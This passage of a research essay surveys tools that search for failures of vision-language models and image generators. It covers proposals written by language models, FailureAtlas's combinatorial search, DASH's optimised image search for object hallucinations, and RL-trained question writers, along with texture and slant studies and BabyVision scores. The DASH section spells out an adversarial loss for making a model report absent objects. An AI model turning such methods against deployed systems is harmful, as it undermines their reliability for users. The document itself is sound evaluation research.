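A language model may not propose a failure even when published work describes it. Tong and colleagues cite work from 2020 on negation in a language model and work from 2022 on spatial relations in image generators, but GPT-4 listed neither failure when it wasn't given the pairs. Perhaps there was too little of this work, or the prompt didn't elicit it. The results of repeating the experiment now would be hard to interpret, because the list of 14 failures has been on the web since 2023 and newer models have probably been trained on it.

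No one seems to have published a count of the failure modes that current language models list when asked. Researchers could fairly easily ask several models many times, then compare how often each failure comes up with its frequency in captions, its frequency in research papers, and the target model's measured error rate. If frequency in papers predicted the proposals much better than error rates did, that would be good evidence of a bias.

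Jain and colleagues come closest to such a measurement, using a small VLM that sees each image before writing questions about it. Before reinforcement learning, its questions covered 109 skills, and the target got 32.2% of the valid ones wrong. After training, the questions covered 126 skills, and the target got 47.6% of the valid ones wrong. In the paper's example of how questions about one image changed during training, early questions were about whole objects, such as their number or kind, and later ones were about surface texture, shape and material.

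The question writer readily produced counting questions. When Jain and colleagues removed the rewards for variety, it settled on a few templates, such as "How many...", and the target model's error rate on its questions rose to 66.7%.

This is weak evidence, because the order of questions comes from a single image and the model that writes the questions has only 3 billion parameters. Training also didn't widen the search in every direction, since the untrained model and the other methods without reinforcement learning covered six skills that the trained versions missed, including reading waveforms and recognising user interfaces. Still, the evidence suggests that a language model is less likely to propose failures involving texture and fine geometry than failures of counting.

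### Whether better models would propose more

Tong and colleagues expect tools like theirs to improve as language models do. In their tests, GPT-3.5 named 8 failures, Claude v1.3 named 11 and GPT-4 named 14. All three models read pairs from the same collections, so the better models got more out of the same evidence. The tests didn't measure whether they would also think of more failures without it.

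Jain and colleagues report more direct but mixed evidence. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter question writer with a 7-billion-parameter one produced harder questions, raising the error rate of all three targets, for example from 29.4% to 39.0% for the strongest. But the larger model's questions covered slightly fewer skills for each target, with drops from 126 to 121, from 103 to 96 and from 116 to 104. Asking for more questions per image during training did widen the search. The small model covered 78 skills with one question per image, 126 with two and 137 with four.

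Research on scientific hypotheses points the same way, though the comparison may be weak. *HypoSpace* (2025) tested models on problems whose valid hypotheses can all be listed. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found only 60% to 70% of them, mainly because they repeated themselves. Combining models may not help much either. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) used a set of materials science papers to compare ten hypotheses from a single model with ten from ten different models. The effective number of distinct hypotheses, which discounts near-duplicates, rose only from 2.9 to 3.6.

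Newer models may well produce fewer repeated proposals. But a model that has learned more of the literature will also be better at proposing failures already described there, which is a different ability from proposing undocumented ones.

### Listing combinations instead of sampling them

Another way around the problem is to search systematically instead of sampling. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with combinations of 758 objects and 437 attributes, so it considers unlikely combinations as well as likely ones. Its tool, FailureAtlas, first asks an image generator for 25 images of each object alone. A VLM then picks the best description of each image from a list of similar options. If fewer than 80% of the VLM's answers match the prompt, the combination counts as a failure, and the tool skips everything that adds further attributes to it. For example, if the generator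 fails on "dog", the tool doesn't test "jumping dog". If at least 80% match, the tool adds an attribute and tests again, up to a maximum of two attributes.

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, this found 247,430 failures among 439,467 combinations, and 162 of the 758 objects failed without any attributes. It had trouble with a sitting zebra and a dusty chopstick, which a language model proposing failures seems unlikely to suggest early on. SDXL Turbo, a later generator, drew a paper aeroplane when asked for a paper helicopter. Some of the recorded failures will be mistakes by the checking model, which agreed with people about 96% of the time on objects and about 85% on attributes.

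Chen and colleagues also compared the failures of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a sample of a million LAION captions. On average, the objects and attributes that the model drew badly were rarer in the captions, though some fairly common ones, such as "badminton" and "sensor", also failed. Where this pattern holds, a proposer that follows caption frequency would tend to under-sample the concepts that the generator draws worst, a bias that a systematic search avoids.

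Text frequency still affects the search through its vocabulary. A language model wrote the first list of words, and Chen and colleagues added terms that came up often in COCO captions and in a benchmark for image generators. A language model then removed combinations that it classed as implausible. For both generators, each object that passed on its own went on to the next round with about 225 of the 437 attributes on average, so this filter probably removed nearly half of the combinations. Many of those must have been nonsense, but the filter could also have removed combinations that exist but that nobody writes about.

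Chen and colleagues report that their vocabulary covers around 90% of the objects and attributes in four existing collections of captions and written prompts. This figure therefore measures how well the vocabulary matches other text. The vocabulary is uneven, with about 41 attributes for style, 9 for quantity and 5 for volume and spatial depth. Each prompt has only one kind of object, so the search leaves out prompts such as "a cup to the left of a plate".

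Some of these gaps are easy to fill. If "grainy" isn't on the list, adding it would create at most 758 new combinations in the second round, which is a small increase. But someone has to think of the word first, and a particular kind of grain that has no name can't go on the list. Finding that kind of grain would take a search that adjusts the images themselves in response to the target's errors, as one version of a tool called DASH does.

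## Failures proposed in words compared with failures found by search

No published experiment cleanly compares a search that uses words with one that doesn't, but *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) comes close. It looked for objects that VLMs report seeing in photographs that don't contain them. It ran the search twice for each object, once using a language model's suggestions unchanged, and once starting from the same suggestions but then adjusting images until the target model made the mistake.

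### Two searches for the same mistake

The target receives an image and a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" It fails if it answers yes when there is no leopard. Augustin and colleagues repeated this for 380 kinds of object, some very rare, from four image collections.

In the language version, Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) writes 50 prompts per object. The prompts must describe things that often appear in photographs alongside the object, without mentioning the object or any of its parts. For "hummingbird", a garden full of red flowers is a good prompt, while a small bird with iridescent feathers is a bad one. Llama checks and rewrites its list once, without receiving any of the target model's outputs.

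The optimised version gives the same 50 prompts to an image generator, a variant of Stable Diffusion XL that draws a picture in a single step. It then adjusts the generator's input C to minimise

L(C) = −log p_VLM("Yes" | q(C), question) − log(1 − p_det(object | q(C))),

where q(C) is the picture that the generator draws from C. The first term is small when the target gives "Yes" a high probability. The second is small when a separate object detector, OWLv2, has little confidence that the object is there. Without the second term, the easiest way to get a "yes" about leopards would be to draw a leopard.

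In one example, for "pill bottle", the target's probability of answering yes rose from 0.21 to 0.87 while the detector's confidence was 0.00 before and after, so the loss fell from 1.56 to 0.14. If the picture had contained a bottle that the detector recognised with 90% confidence, the second term of the loss alone would have been 2.30.

C consists of the random noise that the generator starts from and the numerical encoding of the prompt. The program adjusts these numbers 25 times, each time in a direction that should lower the loss, and keeps the best picture. After a few steps, the encoding probably no longer corresponds to any sentence, so the search can go beyond what someone could type. Augustin and colleagues deliberately limited the search to what the generator can draw, because adjusting the pixels directly usually produces images that fool one model through meaningless noise.

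Both versions use the generated pictures only as queries in a four-step search for real photographs in ReLAION-5B, a huge collection of web images.

1. Each prompt or picture retrieves the 20 nearest photographs by CLIP similarity, which makes 1,000 per object.
2. The program drops a photograph if the detector's confidence is above 0.1 or if the target correctly answers no.
3. For each remaining photograph, the program retrieves 50 similar ones, skips near-duplicates, and filters them in the same way. This tests whether the mistake recurs.
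4. The program groups the photographs that pass into clusters by visual similarity.

The third step searches by image in both versions, so even the language version can find images that don't match its prompts. Neither version names the clusters.

### What the optimised search added

Augustin and colleagues tested PaliGemma, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT that differ in their language model (Vicuna or Mistral).

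| Target | Search | Photographs | Clusters | Clusters per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | Language | 99,300 | 1,892 | 5.0 |
| PaliGemma | Optimised | 221,700 | 3,895 | 10.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | Language | 162,400 | 3,632 | 9.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | Optimised | 252,000 | 4,632 | 12.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | Language | 78,500 | 2,001 | 5.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | Optimised | 133,800 | 3,229 | 8.5 |

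The optimised search found 2.1 times as many clusters for PaliGemma, 1.6 times as many for the Mistral version and 1.3 times as many for the Vicuna version. The gain may be smaller for Vicuna because that model answers yes more often in general, so ordinary prompts already often produced wrong answers.

False alarms don't explain why the optimised search found more photographs than the language version. For PaliGemma, Augustin and colleagues checked ten of the optimised search's photographs for each object. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were unclear. Most of the errors came from a few categories, such as "car", where the detector didn't count trucks or vans. Removing the combined 13% from the optimised search's total, and nothing from the language version's, would still leave the optimised search with almost twice as many.

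For all three targets, the photographs from the optimised search were also further from the 50 original prompts, measured by CLIP distance to the nearest one. This difference is partly a result of the method, because the language version starts by retrieving the photographs closest to its prompts.

For "dam", with the Vicuna version as the target, the language search found four clusters containing 84 photographs, all of waterfalls and other water. The optimised search found these too, but had ten clusters and 186 photographs in total. The clusters that the language search missed included orange leaves, sunsets, cartoon frogs, bare feet and a park bench.

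One of the original prompts for "leopard" described the cracks in a rock. As the program adjusted the picture, beads appeared in it, and the search then found real photographs of beads in which PaliGemma wrongly detected a leopard. PaliGemma also mistook colourful wellington boots for an apple, baobab trees for a sausage and stacked oranges for a puck. The language version found failures that were easier to anticipate, such as PaliGemma detecting a fireboat in pictures of water cannons and a cello in pictures of sheet music.

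The extra failures also seem to have been somewhat more specific to one model. Of the photographs that the language version found for PaliGemma, 31% also fooled the Mistral version of LLaVA-NeXT, compared with 23% of those from the optimised search. Across all the pairs of models that Augustin and colleagues tested, photographs from the optimised search fooled the second model less often in 22 of 24 comparisons, though usually by only a few percentage points. General knowledge about images is least likely to help find failures that only one model has.

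### Could the language model have proposed them?

"Beads" is a common word that anyone looking at the photographs could use. The language model could have suggested a pile of beads, but nothing would have led it to connect beads with leopards, so it did not propose this failure.

It's less certain how well "beads" describes the failure. DASH keeps only the photographs that trigger the error, so a cluster doesn't show how often PaliGemma wrongly reports leopards in other pictures of beads. If it makes the mistake only with beads of a certain gloss and spacing, the word will have low precision, and the gloss and spacing may be hard to describe.

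Some of the surprising links may come from language itself. The Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT reported beehives in portraits of women, perhaps because "beehive" is also a hairstyle. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the name "leopard beads", which refers to beads with a leopard pattern, might also have played a role, although the beads in the photographs were of a different kind. Llama 3.1 could probably explain both terms, but it was told to list only things that appear in photographs alongside the object, and the hairstyle rarely appears next to a hive. Asking for things that share the object's name or shape might have produced the hairstyle, the oranges and perhaps the baobab trees.

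The two versions also differed in feedback. The optimised search tested the target after each adjustment, roughly 1,250 times per object (50 prompts with 25 steps each), while the language model received no results. The experiment therefore compares searching with feedback and guessing without it at least as much as it compares images and words. Retrieval may also explain some of the gap. Augustin and colleagues point out that a prompt can describe a real weakness and still fail because CLIP returns the wrong photographs.

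The optimised search also depends on language. It starts from written prompts, both the question and the detector use the object's name, and it relies on CLIP to find real photographs. For the missed cyclists, the program might learn to add camera grain to a picture if grain affected the target's answer. But CLIP's training captions rarely mention grain, so CLIP could then return clean photographs taken at dusk.

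DASH also looks for the opposite mistake, where a model reports an object that isn't there. Augustin and colleagues searched for missed objects only on a small scale, using the language version, and found that the detector worked less well for this.

The clusters were still useful without names. When Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on photographs from both searches and photographs that did contain the objects, its accuracy on a separate test of the same mistake rose from 56.4% to 68.0%. Its scores on general image questions and captioning fell slightly.

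### What a fair test of inexpressibility would need

A fairer comparison would give the language model the same feedback as the image search. It could write prompts, see which photographs fooled the target and revise them, with the same number of tests of the target. If it still missed most of the extra clusters, lack of feedback couldn't be the reason.

That would show that language models don't propose these failures, but not that nobody can describe them. To test this, researchers could split each extra cluster in half. One group of people, or several language models, would compare the first half with similar photographs that the target handled correctly and write a short description of how the failures differ. A second group, who hadn't seen the cluster, would use only that description to pick out the other half from a new set of similar photographs. Their precision and recall would measure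 how well the failure can be put into words.

The result would need to be compared with a method that doesn't use words, such as a classifier trained on the embeddings of the first half. Suppose half of the photographs to be sorted are failures, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the classifier is right 85% of the time and people with the best description are right 55% of the time, a pattern exists and the description has missed it. If the classifier also does no better than guessing, there might be no pattern, or the embeddings might not capture it. A third group could sort the photographs using examples instead of a description, which would show whether people can see the pattern even if they can't put it into words.

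One poor description of a failure would be weak evidence that it can't be put into words, since a photographer might know a word for it that others lack. The evidence would get stronger as more people with different expertise tried to describe the failure and couldn't.

Unfiltered camera footage would be a better source of failures without a description than DASH's clusters. The clusters would be a convenient place to start, since Augustin and colleagues have released their data, but the photographs have already passed through CLIP and a detector that works from object names, so these failures may be under-represented.

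### Training a model to ask better questions

Jain and colleagues partly fill in the missing comparison by giving feedback to a question writer that works in words. They use the same 1,000 photographs from COCO throughout.

In the reward formula given earlier, the variety score is

(1 − s) + 1/(1 + n),

where s is the highest cosine similarity between the new question and any earlier question about the same image that the target got wrong, and n is the number of earlier questions, across all images, that began with the same two words. For a question with s = 0.6 whose first two words had appeared four times before, the score is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. After the opening has appeared 99 times, the second part is worth only 0.01.

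GRPO, the training method, has the question writer produce several sets of questions for an image, then makes it more likely to produce sets like those that earned more than the group's average reward.

The best method without reinforcement learning, ConMe, wrote new questions after seeing the target's first answers, and the target got 39.9% of the valid ones wrong. The rate was 32.2% for the untrained question writer, 38.4% for one repeatedly fine-tuned on its own successful questions, and 47.6% for the one trained with reinforcement learning. Feedback therefore helps a search in words too, and how much it helps depends a good deal on how the tool uses it.

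Jain and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the question writer on questions from existing tests of VLM failures before the reinforcement learning. This raised the failure rate further, to 50.7%, but the questions covered only 109 skills, the same number as before any training and 17 fewer than with reinforcement learning alone.

The target also failed more often on the 11 skills that only the trained versions covered (about 50% on average) than on the six that only the other methods covered (about 28%). One of the 11, seeing how connectors join, remained hard for larger targets. The target with 3 billion parameters failed on 54.6% of these questions, one with 7 billion on 48.2%, and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B on 41.3%. Matching patterns, another of the 11, was mostly a weakness of the smaller models, and its failure rate fell from 56.4% to 21.2%.

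In their conclusion, Jain and colleagues describe the rise from 109 to 126 skills as 16% more failures. But these numbers count the skills that the questions tested, and the target answered many of those questions correctly.

Human ratings moderately support the results. With five raters per case, the raters agreed with the evaluation model on 80% of 2,000 verdicts about whether a question was valid, compared with the 75% already mentioned for verdicts about failures. Some disagreement is expected because the trained model's questions can be hard to follow. One asks about a traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign, and it isn't obvious what "south-west" means in a photograph. Jain and colleagues report that the human ratings confirm the gain over the other methods, but the size of that gain is less certain than the percentages suggest.

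According to *Differences That Matter* (2025), a related tool called AuditDM uses a multimodal model to diagnose a target model's weaknesses, then generates training data aimed at them, retrains the target and audits it again.

### Where words still filter the questions

In Jain and colleagues' method, a question is valid only if it is grammatical, asks one thing, requires the image and has an unambiguous answer. These rules remove a lot of nonsense, but they probably also remove questions about differences that people can see but can't easily put into a question, such as whether two patches of gravel are equally rough. The trained model could get around this to some extent by describing things indirectly, as in one late question that refers to a "surface sprinkled with granular elements".

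The variety score depends only on the wording of the questions. If the target fails on two photographs for different visual reasons, but the questions have the same wording, they count as the same kind of question. Two differently worded questions can also get a high score when they expose a single visual weakness.

The question writer sees the images, so it could exploit a failure that has no name. Suppose the target missed cyclists in photographs with camera grain. Asking "Is there a cyclist?" would then earn a reward only on the grainy photographs, and the question writer might learn to ask it mainly about those, even though no question mentioned grain.

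The report would lose this information. To produce the list of skills, a VLM names the abilities that each question requires, a program clusters these names, and a language model labels the clusters. The cyclist question would probably end up under a label such as "object detection". Even if the VLM mentioned grain for a few questions, grain might still fall short of the 21 questions that a skill needs to stay on the list.

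### Editing an image's numerical code

VLTest, the tool by Duan, Lin and Yang, alters images through VQGAN, a network that can turn an image of 256 by 256 pixels into a 32 by 32 grid of codes and back. Each code is one of 8,192 entries in a fixed list. VLTest finds the 15 most frequent codes in an image and replaces each one, wherever it appears, with the r-th most similar code, where r is a number from 1 to 8,191.

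Given the image and the list of codes, r identifies the altered image exactly and takes only 13 bits. Most of these changes probably have no name or usable phrase to describe them, even though each has a short rule.

VLTest then discards images whose similarity to the original, measured by an open version of CLIP, is below 0.90. This filter may help with texture, because a difference that CLIP barely registers passes easily. DASH can lose such a difference because it uses CLIP to find examples. If the target's answer changes, a checker VLM compares the new image with the original and its known answer. It first decides whether the known answer still holds, and then whether the target's answer is wrong.

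Duan and colleagues tested VLTest on six pairings of task and model across three tasks. When it changed only the image, VLTest found between 37 and 79 confirmed failures per 1,000 calls to the target model. An adapted version of SINVAD, an earlier tool that searches a similar space by mutation and selection, found between 19 and 43. In a small sample, human annotators agreed with about nine in ten of VLTest's confirmed failures from image changes. Neither method uses a language model to propose the image changes, so the comparison doesn't show whether a language-based search would have missed these failures.

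VLTest also combines altered images with reworded text to find cases where the target handles either change alone but not both together. In one example, the caption "Two women play tennis on a blue court" became "Two females are playing tennis on a blue court", and the image edit changed the shade and texture of the court. The target accepted the caption after either change alone but rejected it after both, although the caption was still correct.

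Two of the three authors sorted 180 failures of this combined kind by hand into five types: attaching a property to the wrong thing or confusing one thing with another (52), spatial or other relations (46), quantity and scope (34), word meaning or reference (29), and fine-grained categories or parts (19). These types describe what the target got wrong rather than the visual change that triggered the mistake, so none of them includes texture or shade, even though the tennis edit changed both.

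Duan and colleagues note that their totals count failing inputs, not distinct faults. An engineer could look for patterns by making the same replacement in thousands of images, such as code 4,021 with code 377, and measuring the failure rate. If the rate rose sharply, the engineer would have found a systematic failure with an exact description that nobody could understand, which would make it hard to report to a developer.

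The main limit of this approach is what VQGAN can represent. Encoding and decoding an image without editing it changed the target's answer in 4% to 9% of the cases that Duan and colleagues used, so some detail must be lost or altered. Real camera grain might well disappear before the search begins. The new images also stay close to the originals. VLTest can change the surface of a tennis court, but it is very unlikely to turn a rock face into beads, which the optimised search in DASH did.

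Duan and colleagues describe several other tools that search a generator's numerical space, all built for image classifiers. CIT4DNN divides the space into discrete values and covers their combinations systematically, much as FailureAtlas does with words. Mimicry searches for images near the boundary between two labels. Tools like these don't need a proposer, but a generator can't easily produce a kind of image that was missing from its training data, whether or not that kind has a name.

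### Sampling rendered scenes

A program can also build a scene from numbers and render it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes an algorithm that does this with simple solid shapes. The algorithm picks a type, size and orientation for each object, places it on the floor or attaches it to another object, and rejects any placement that would make two objects intersect.

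The algorithm then makes a slightly wrong version of the scene by swapping, deleting, moving, resizing or lifting an object. It compares the outlines of the two versions from a given direction and keeps the pair only if their overlap is between a lower and an upper limit. The two versions therefore look similar but never identical, and the algorithm can vary the difference much more finely than words like "slightly higher" allow.

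Because the program has the position of every object, it can work out many correct answers without a checker to examine the picture. It can also relate failures directly to numbers. A result such as "errors double when the outlines overlap by more than 90%" is easy to state, but a language model would be unlikely to propose that threshold in advance. The sampling step doesn't use the target's answers, so it covers the chosen range evenly instead of concentrating on inputs where the target fails.

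The range still depends on what the programmer thought to include. A simulator for the road example could vary the strength, size and colour of camera noise, and so cover thousands of kinds of noise that have no name. But the programmer would first have to suspect that noise matters, and the rendered noise would have to resemble the real camera's.

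## Texture and fine geometry

Texture and fine geometry are good tests of how often missing vocabulary hinders a language-based search. English has names for thousands of objects, far fewer for surfaces, and almost none for the exact shape of a curved edge.

### How far texture words go

In *The Texture Lexicon*, Bhushan, Rao and Lohse (1997) asked people to sort 98 English words for visual texture into groups. The words formed eleven main clusters, ranging from random patterns to repetitive ones. In a second experiment, people matched words to pictures of textures, and the clusters of words corresponded fairly well to clusters of images. English speakers therefore seem to agree broadly on what these words mean.

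Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2014) drew on that list for the Describable Textures Dataset, introduced in *Describing Textures in the Wild*. The dataset has 120 images for each of 47 terms, including "cracked", "veined", "woven" and "polka-dotted". They found the images by searching the web for the terms, so a texture that nobody has a word for had little chance of being included.

Forty-seven terms can distinguish relatively few textures. Choosing one conveys about 5.6 bits, and there are 1,081 possible pairs. The terms are also broad. "Cracked" fits both a dry lake bed and an old teacup, whatever the width, spacing or direction of the cracks.

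In *Differential Ineffability and the Senses*, Levinson and Majid (2014) ask why some sensory content is harder to put into words. The reason may be partly how the mind connects perception to language and partly what a culture has had reason to talk about. Gaps in vocabulary due to culture are easier to fill. Potters, for instance, call fine cracks in a glaze "crazing", and engineers could coin words for kinds of camera grain if they needed them often enough.

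This work mainly covers words and short phrases, but a texture can be described even if there is no word for it. "Thin parallel lines, 3 mm apart at the left edge and half that at the right" contains no special texture term, yet anyone with a ruler can check it. Researchers could measure how much of texture is expressible with the same kind of test as for DASH's clusters, where one group writes descriptions and another sorts by them, but starting from an even sample of surfaces.

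### Slant that models represent but don't report

A number can describe some geometric properties without special vocabulary. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs can judge how steeply a surface slopes when its texture is the only clue.

Their images show two flat surfaces that meet in a fold, like an open book. The fold is either a ridge pointing towards the viewer or a valley pointing away. Random polka dots cover both surfaces, and there is no shading, colour or outline to help. The dots look smaller and more squashed where the surface recedes. If σ is the optical slant (the angle that the local distortion of the dots reflects) and FOV is the width of the view in degrees, the true slant is

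σ − FOV/4 for a ridge, and σ + FOV/4 for a valley.

With an optical slant of 40° and a view 20° wide, a ridge slopes at 35° and a valley at 45°. Ten slants, ten view widths and two kinds of fold give 200 conditions. Zhang and colleagues drew each condition with 12 different dot patterns and kept 400 of the 2,400 images for testing.

The human figures come from earlier experiments on images of this kind. People consistently underestimate slant, judging it to be about 0.56 of its true value, so a 50° slope looks like 28°. Their estimates still rise steadily with the real angle. They correctly tell ridges from valleys 86% of the time overall, but can only guess when the view is just 5° wide.

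The models mostly gave the same few answers whatever the image, usually 0°, 45° or −45° (negative angles are valleys). Zhang and colleagues tried plain and technical wording, hints about how dots distort, and four labelled examples, but none helped consistently. One small model, Moondream, copied the "−23" from the prompt's format example.

Twelve other models, most of them recent, behaved much the same way. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered exactly −45° for 301 of the 400 test images, and Qwen3.6-35B answered exactly 0° for 274. The GPT models' answers varied more. But for each of the twelve, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the answers explained at most 16% of the variation in the true slant, and the models correctly told ridges from valleys only 46% to 58% of the time.

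To find out where the information is lost, Zhang and colleagues used a probe, which reads information from a model's internal representations rather than from its verbal answer. They took the visual features that three VLMs pass to their language models, averaged them over each image, and fitted a linear formula to predict the slant. On the test images, the probes produced more than 330 different angles and had an R² between 0.83 and 0.89, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

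Those scores are less decisive than they look. The average errors of 10° to 15° suggest that the probes predicted signed angles, with ridges positive and valleys negative. If so, a formula that used only the kind of fold, ridge or valley, and gave the average angle for each would score about 0.93 on these images. The result for optical slant is better evidence, because that angle has no sign. One probe recovered it from Qwen2.5-VL-3B's features with an R² of 0.988, and another identified the kind of fold 96% of the time. The language model therefore receives finely graded information about slant.

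Fine-tuning provides the most direct evidence that words can carry this information. After Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the 2,000 remaining images, its average error fell from 48.3° to 4.7°, and it told ridges from valleys 96.8% of the time, up from 50%. They stress that the trained model's answers still bunch at certain values, but its most common answer accounted for only 10 of the 400, and it used 171 different angles where the true slants had 200.

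The model could already produce the phrase "thirty-seven degrees", so the failure isn't a gap in its vocabulary. The untrained model had the information but didn't turn it into the right number, and it is less clear why. Zhang and colleagues note that round numbers are very common in text, and they speculate that training on one word or digit at a time does little to make a model's numbers vary smoothly. Switching off individual attention heads (small components of the language model) didn't remove the tendency toward round numbers. The experiments cover only polka dots, so other textures might give different results.

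"Answers 0° or 45° whatever the slope" describes this failure briefly and accurately, but a search tool could still miss it. A proposer might never suggest testing slant from texture alone, and an image generator asked for "a surface sloping at 37°" is unlikely to get the angle right. Marking answers one at a time would also hide the pattern, because each would look like an ordinary inaccuracy. The repetition would become obvious only when someone plotted the answers against the true angles.

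### Questions about material

Models look much better at texture when the questions come with answers in words. *UniPercept* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of how well VLMs perceive aesthetics, image quality, and structure and texture. One part asks about materials, and a typical answer is "glossy and smooth".

Twelve of the 15 general-purpose models scored between 58% and 82% on material, where guessing gives about 25%. The other three, all from the Qwen family, scored 19% to 25%. Since a smaller Qwen model scored 75%, those three may have had trouble with the answer format rather than the textures. The paper's text puts most models below 50%, which doesn't match its table.

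The results on geometry are harder to draw conclusions from. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91% and GPT-4o 33%, but the percentages are consistent with a set of only 33 questions. GPT-4o's results on structure and texture are also identical to InternVL3-8B's in every column, so one of the two rows was probably copied by mistake.

Cao and colleagues also asked the models to rate how rich each image was in structure and texture, and compared the resulting rankings with their own scores. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the orders matched, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. GPT-4o's correlation was −0.003, Gemini 2.5 Pro's was −0.230, and that of the best general model, InternVL3.5-38B, was 0.262. A model they trained for such tasks reached 0.778. On the material questions, however, it scored 82.44%, the same as the best general model.

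This resembles the slant result, since the models handled named options but failed when they had to give a graded number. The evidence is weaker here because the reference scores are weighted counts of attributes in each image, so a model could have a reasonable idea of "rich texture" and still rank the images differently from the reference.

The way Cao and colleagues made the questions also limits what we can conclude from the good scores. GPT-4o wrote the questions from templates and written annotations, a second VLM helped filter out about 40%, and people corrected the rest. The test therefore covers only distinctions that had already been put into words. The results suggest that VLMs do fairly well on the textures people usually talk about, but the test can't show much about how they handle others.

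### BabyVision and the "verbalization bottleneck"

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, looked for tasks that don't depend on language. They based their test, BabyVision, on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. It has 388 questions of 22 types, and a typical question asks which piece fits a gap or where a tangled line ends. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. On a set of 20 questions, the model did better than three-year-olds on average but about 20 points worse than six-year-olds.

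The table gives percentages for some of the types that test shape, tracing and spatial imagination.

| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Doubao-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the same figure | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 26.5 |
| Find the different figure | 87.5 | 56.3 | 9.4 | 28.1 |
| Match a figure to its shadow | 100 | 54.4 | 21.7 | 26.1 |
| Connect the lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 2.6 |
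| Lines observation | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 11.1 |
| Maze | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 17.5 |
| Paper folding | 95.8 | 50.0 | 45.8 | 25.0 |
| Rotation patterns | 100 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| All 388 questions | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 30.2 |

The test has fewer than 18 questions per type on average, so the score for each type is rough. Scores for counting stacked blocks were among the lowest, and no model in the main comparison got above 20.5%.

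Chen and colleagues attribute these failures to what they call the verbalization bottleneck. They argue that a VLM turns an image into language-like representations before reasoning about it, and that "visual information that cannot be faithfully expressed in language is lost". For example, the model would keep "a red car on a road" but lose the precise curve of an edge.

This conclusion comes from reading the models' mistakes. In one puzzle, Gemini had to find the piece that fits a gap. It described the options as having a "shoulder", a narrow "neck" or a flat side, and chose the wrong one. In another, it described following three tangled lines to three bins, but swapped two of the endpoints at a crossing.

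These examples fit the diagnosis, but also several others. A model that writes out its reasoning will describe shapes in words whether or not the words caused the error, so the explanation could have looked the same if the image encoder had blurred the outline beforehand. Written reasoning also isn't a reliable record of how a model arrived at its answer. And the final answers are easy to put into words, since about a third of the questions only require choosing an option such as "B".

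The slant study is a problem for the simplest version of the diagnosis, because the visual features that reached the language model still contained graded geometry. The language model may lose this information when it uses the features, but that is different from language being unable to express it.

Chen and colleagues report mixed evidence on the cause. If words were the obstacle, more verbal reasoning shouldn't help much. The version of Qwen3-VL-235B that reasons at length scored 22.2%, compared with 19.5% for the version that doesn't, a small gain that counts against this explanation.

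Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B with reinforcement learning on 1,400 similar puzzles, which raised its score from 13.1% to 17.9%. Its score on tracing tasks fell from 10.8% to 9.6%, and they suggest that tracing is the hardest skill to put into words. But the drop is about as large as the variation between runs of the untrained model. The score on "Find the same figure", which also depends on details that are hard to describe, rose from 3.9% to 15.7%, and the score on completing a flat pattern rose from 23.3% to 45.0%. The score on rotation patterns, which follow a rule that is easy to state, fell from 40.0% to 26.7%.

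Another experiment removed the need for a verbal answer by letting image generators draw on the picture, for example by tracing the route through a maze. The best generator answered 18.3% of 280 adapted questions correctly and solved none of the mazes. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing these scores directly with the VLMs' scores, and image generators may fail for reasons that don't apply to VLMs. Still, the experiment gives little evidence of a visual ability hidden only by the need to answer in words.

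A better test would be to have people solve each puzzle from a VLM's description alone. If they failed but a probe on the same VLM's visual features could find the answer, the description would have lost information that the features contained. If the probe failed too, the encoder would be the more likely cause.

### What the later scores change

Scores on BabyVision have risen fast. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports 65.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, up from 28.9% for the same-sized Qwen3.6-27B. The Qwen3.8 series dates from August 2026, when Alibaba (2026) announced its largest model. With "CI", which probably stands for code interpreter, Qwen3.8-27B scores 85.6%, within nine points of the adults.

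These are the developer's own figures, and the gains aren't universal. In Qwen's table, Claude Opus 4.6 scores only 12.6%. The questions have been public since January, and anyone can collect similar puzzles, as Chen and colleagues did for their training experiment. Some of the rise could therefore come from practice on such puzzles and might not carry over to a surface in a factory or a hospital.

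Even so, the rise from 28.9% to 65.7% makes it hard to maintain that language is a fixed limit. Chen and colleagues thought progress might require new architectures that preserve visual information throughout reasoning. Qwen describes Qwen3.8 as building on Qwen3.5's architecture, so the gain probably came more from training than from a new way of connecting vision and language. If so, much of what looked impossible to put into words was something models hadn't yet learned to describe.

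The further gain of about 20 points with CI is more ambiguous. A model that can run code can crop or enlarge a picture, measure distances, or compare two shapes pixel by pixel. The program works on the image itself, which arguably avoids the verbal bottleneck, but the model still has to write the program as text. Code can specify a curve far more exactly than "a narrow neck" can, so a weakness of everyday English needn't be a weakness of everything a language model can write. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page also describes visual reasoning that runs in an execution environment, which suggests that developers outside Alibaba are taking this approach too.

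BabyVision tests whether a model can solve puzzles, not whether anyone can describe its failures, so its scores have limited relevance to the search tools. All 22 puzzle types have short names, and a proposer could easily suggest a failure such as "loses track of a line where it crosses another." There might be no words for a narrower failure, such as solving most mazes but failing on those with a certain kind of bend. BabyVision has too few questions of each type to show whether such patterns exist.

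### One pattern, four descriptions

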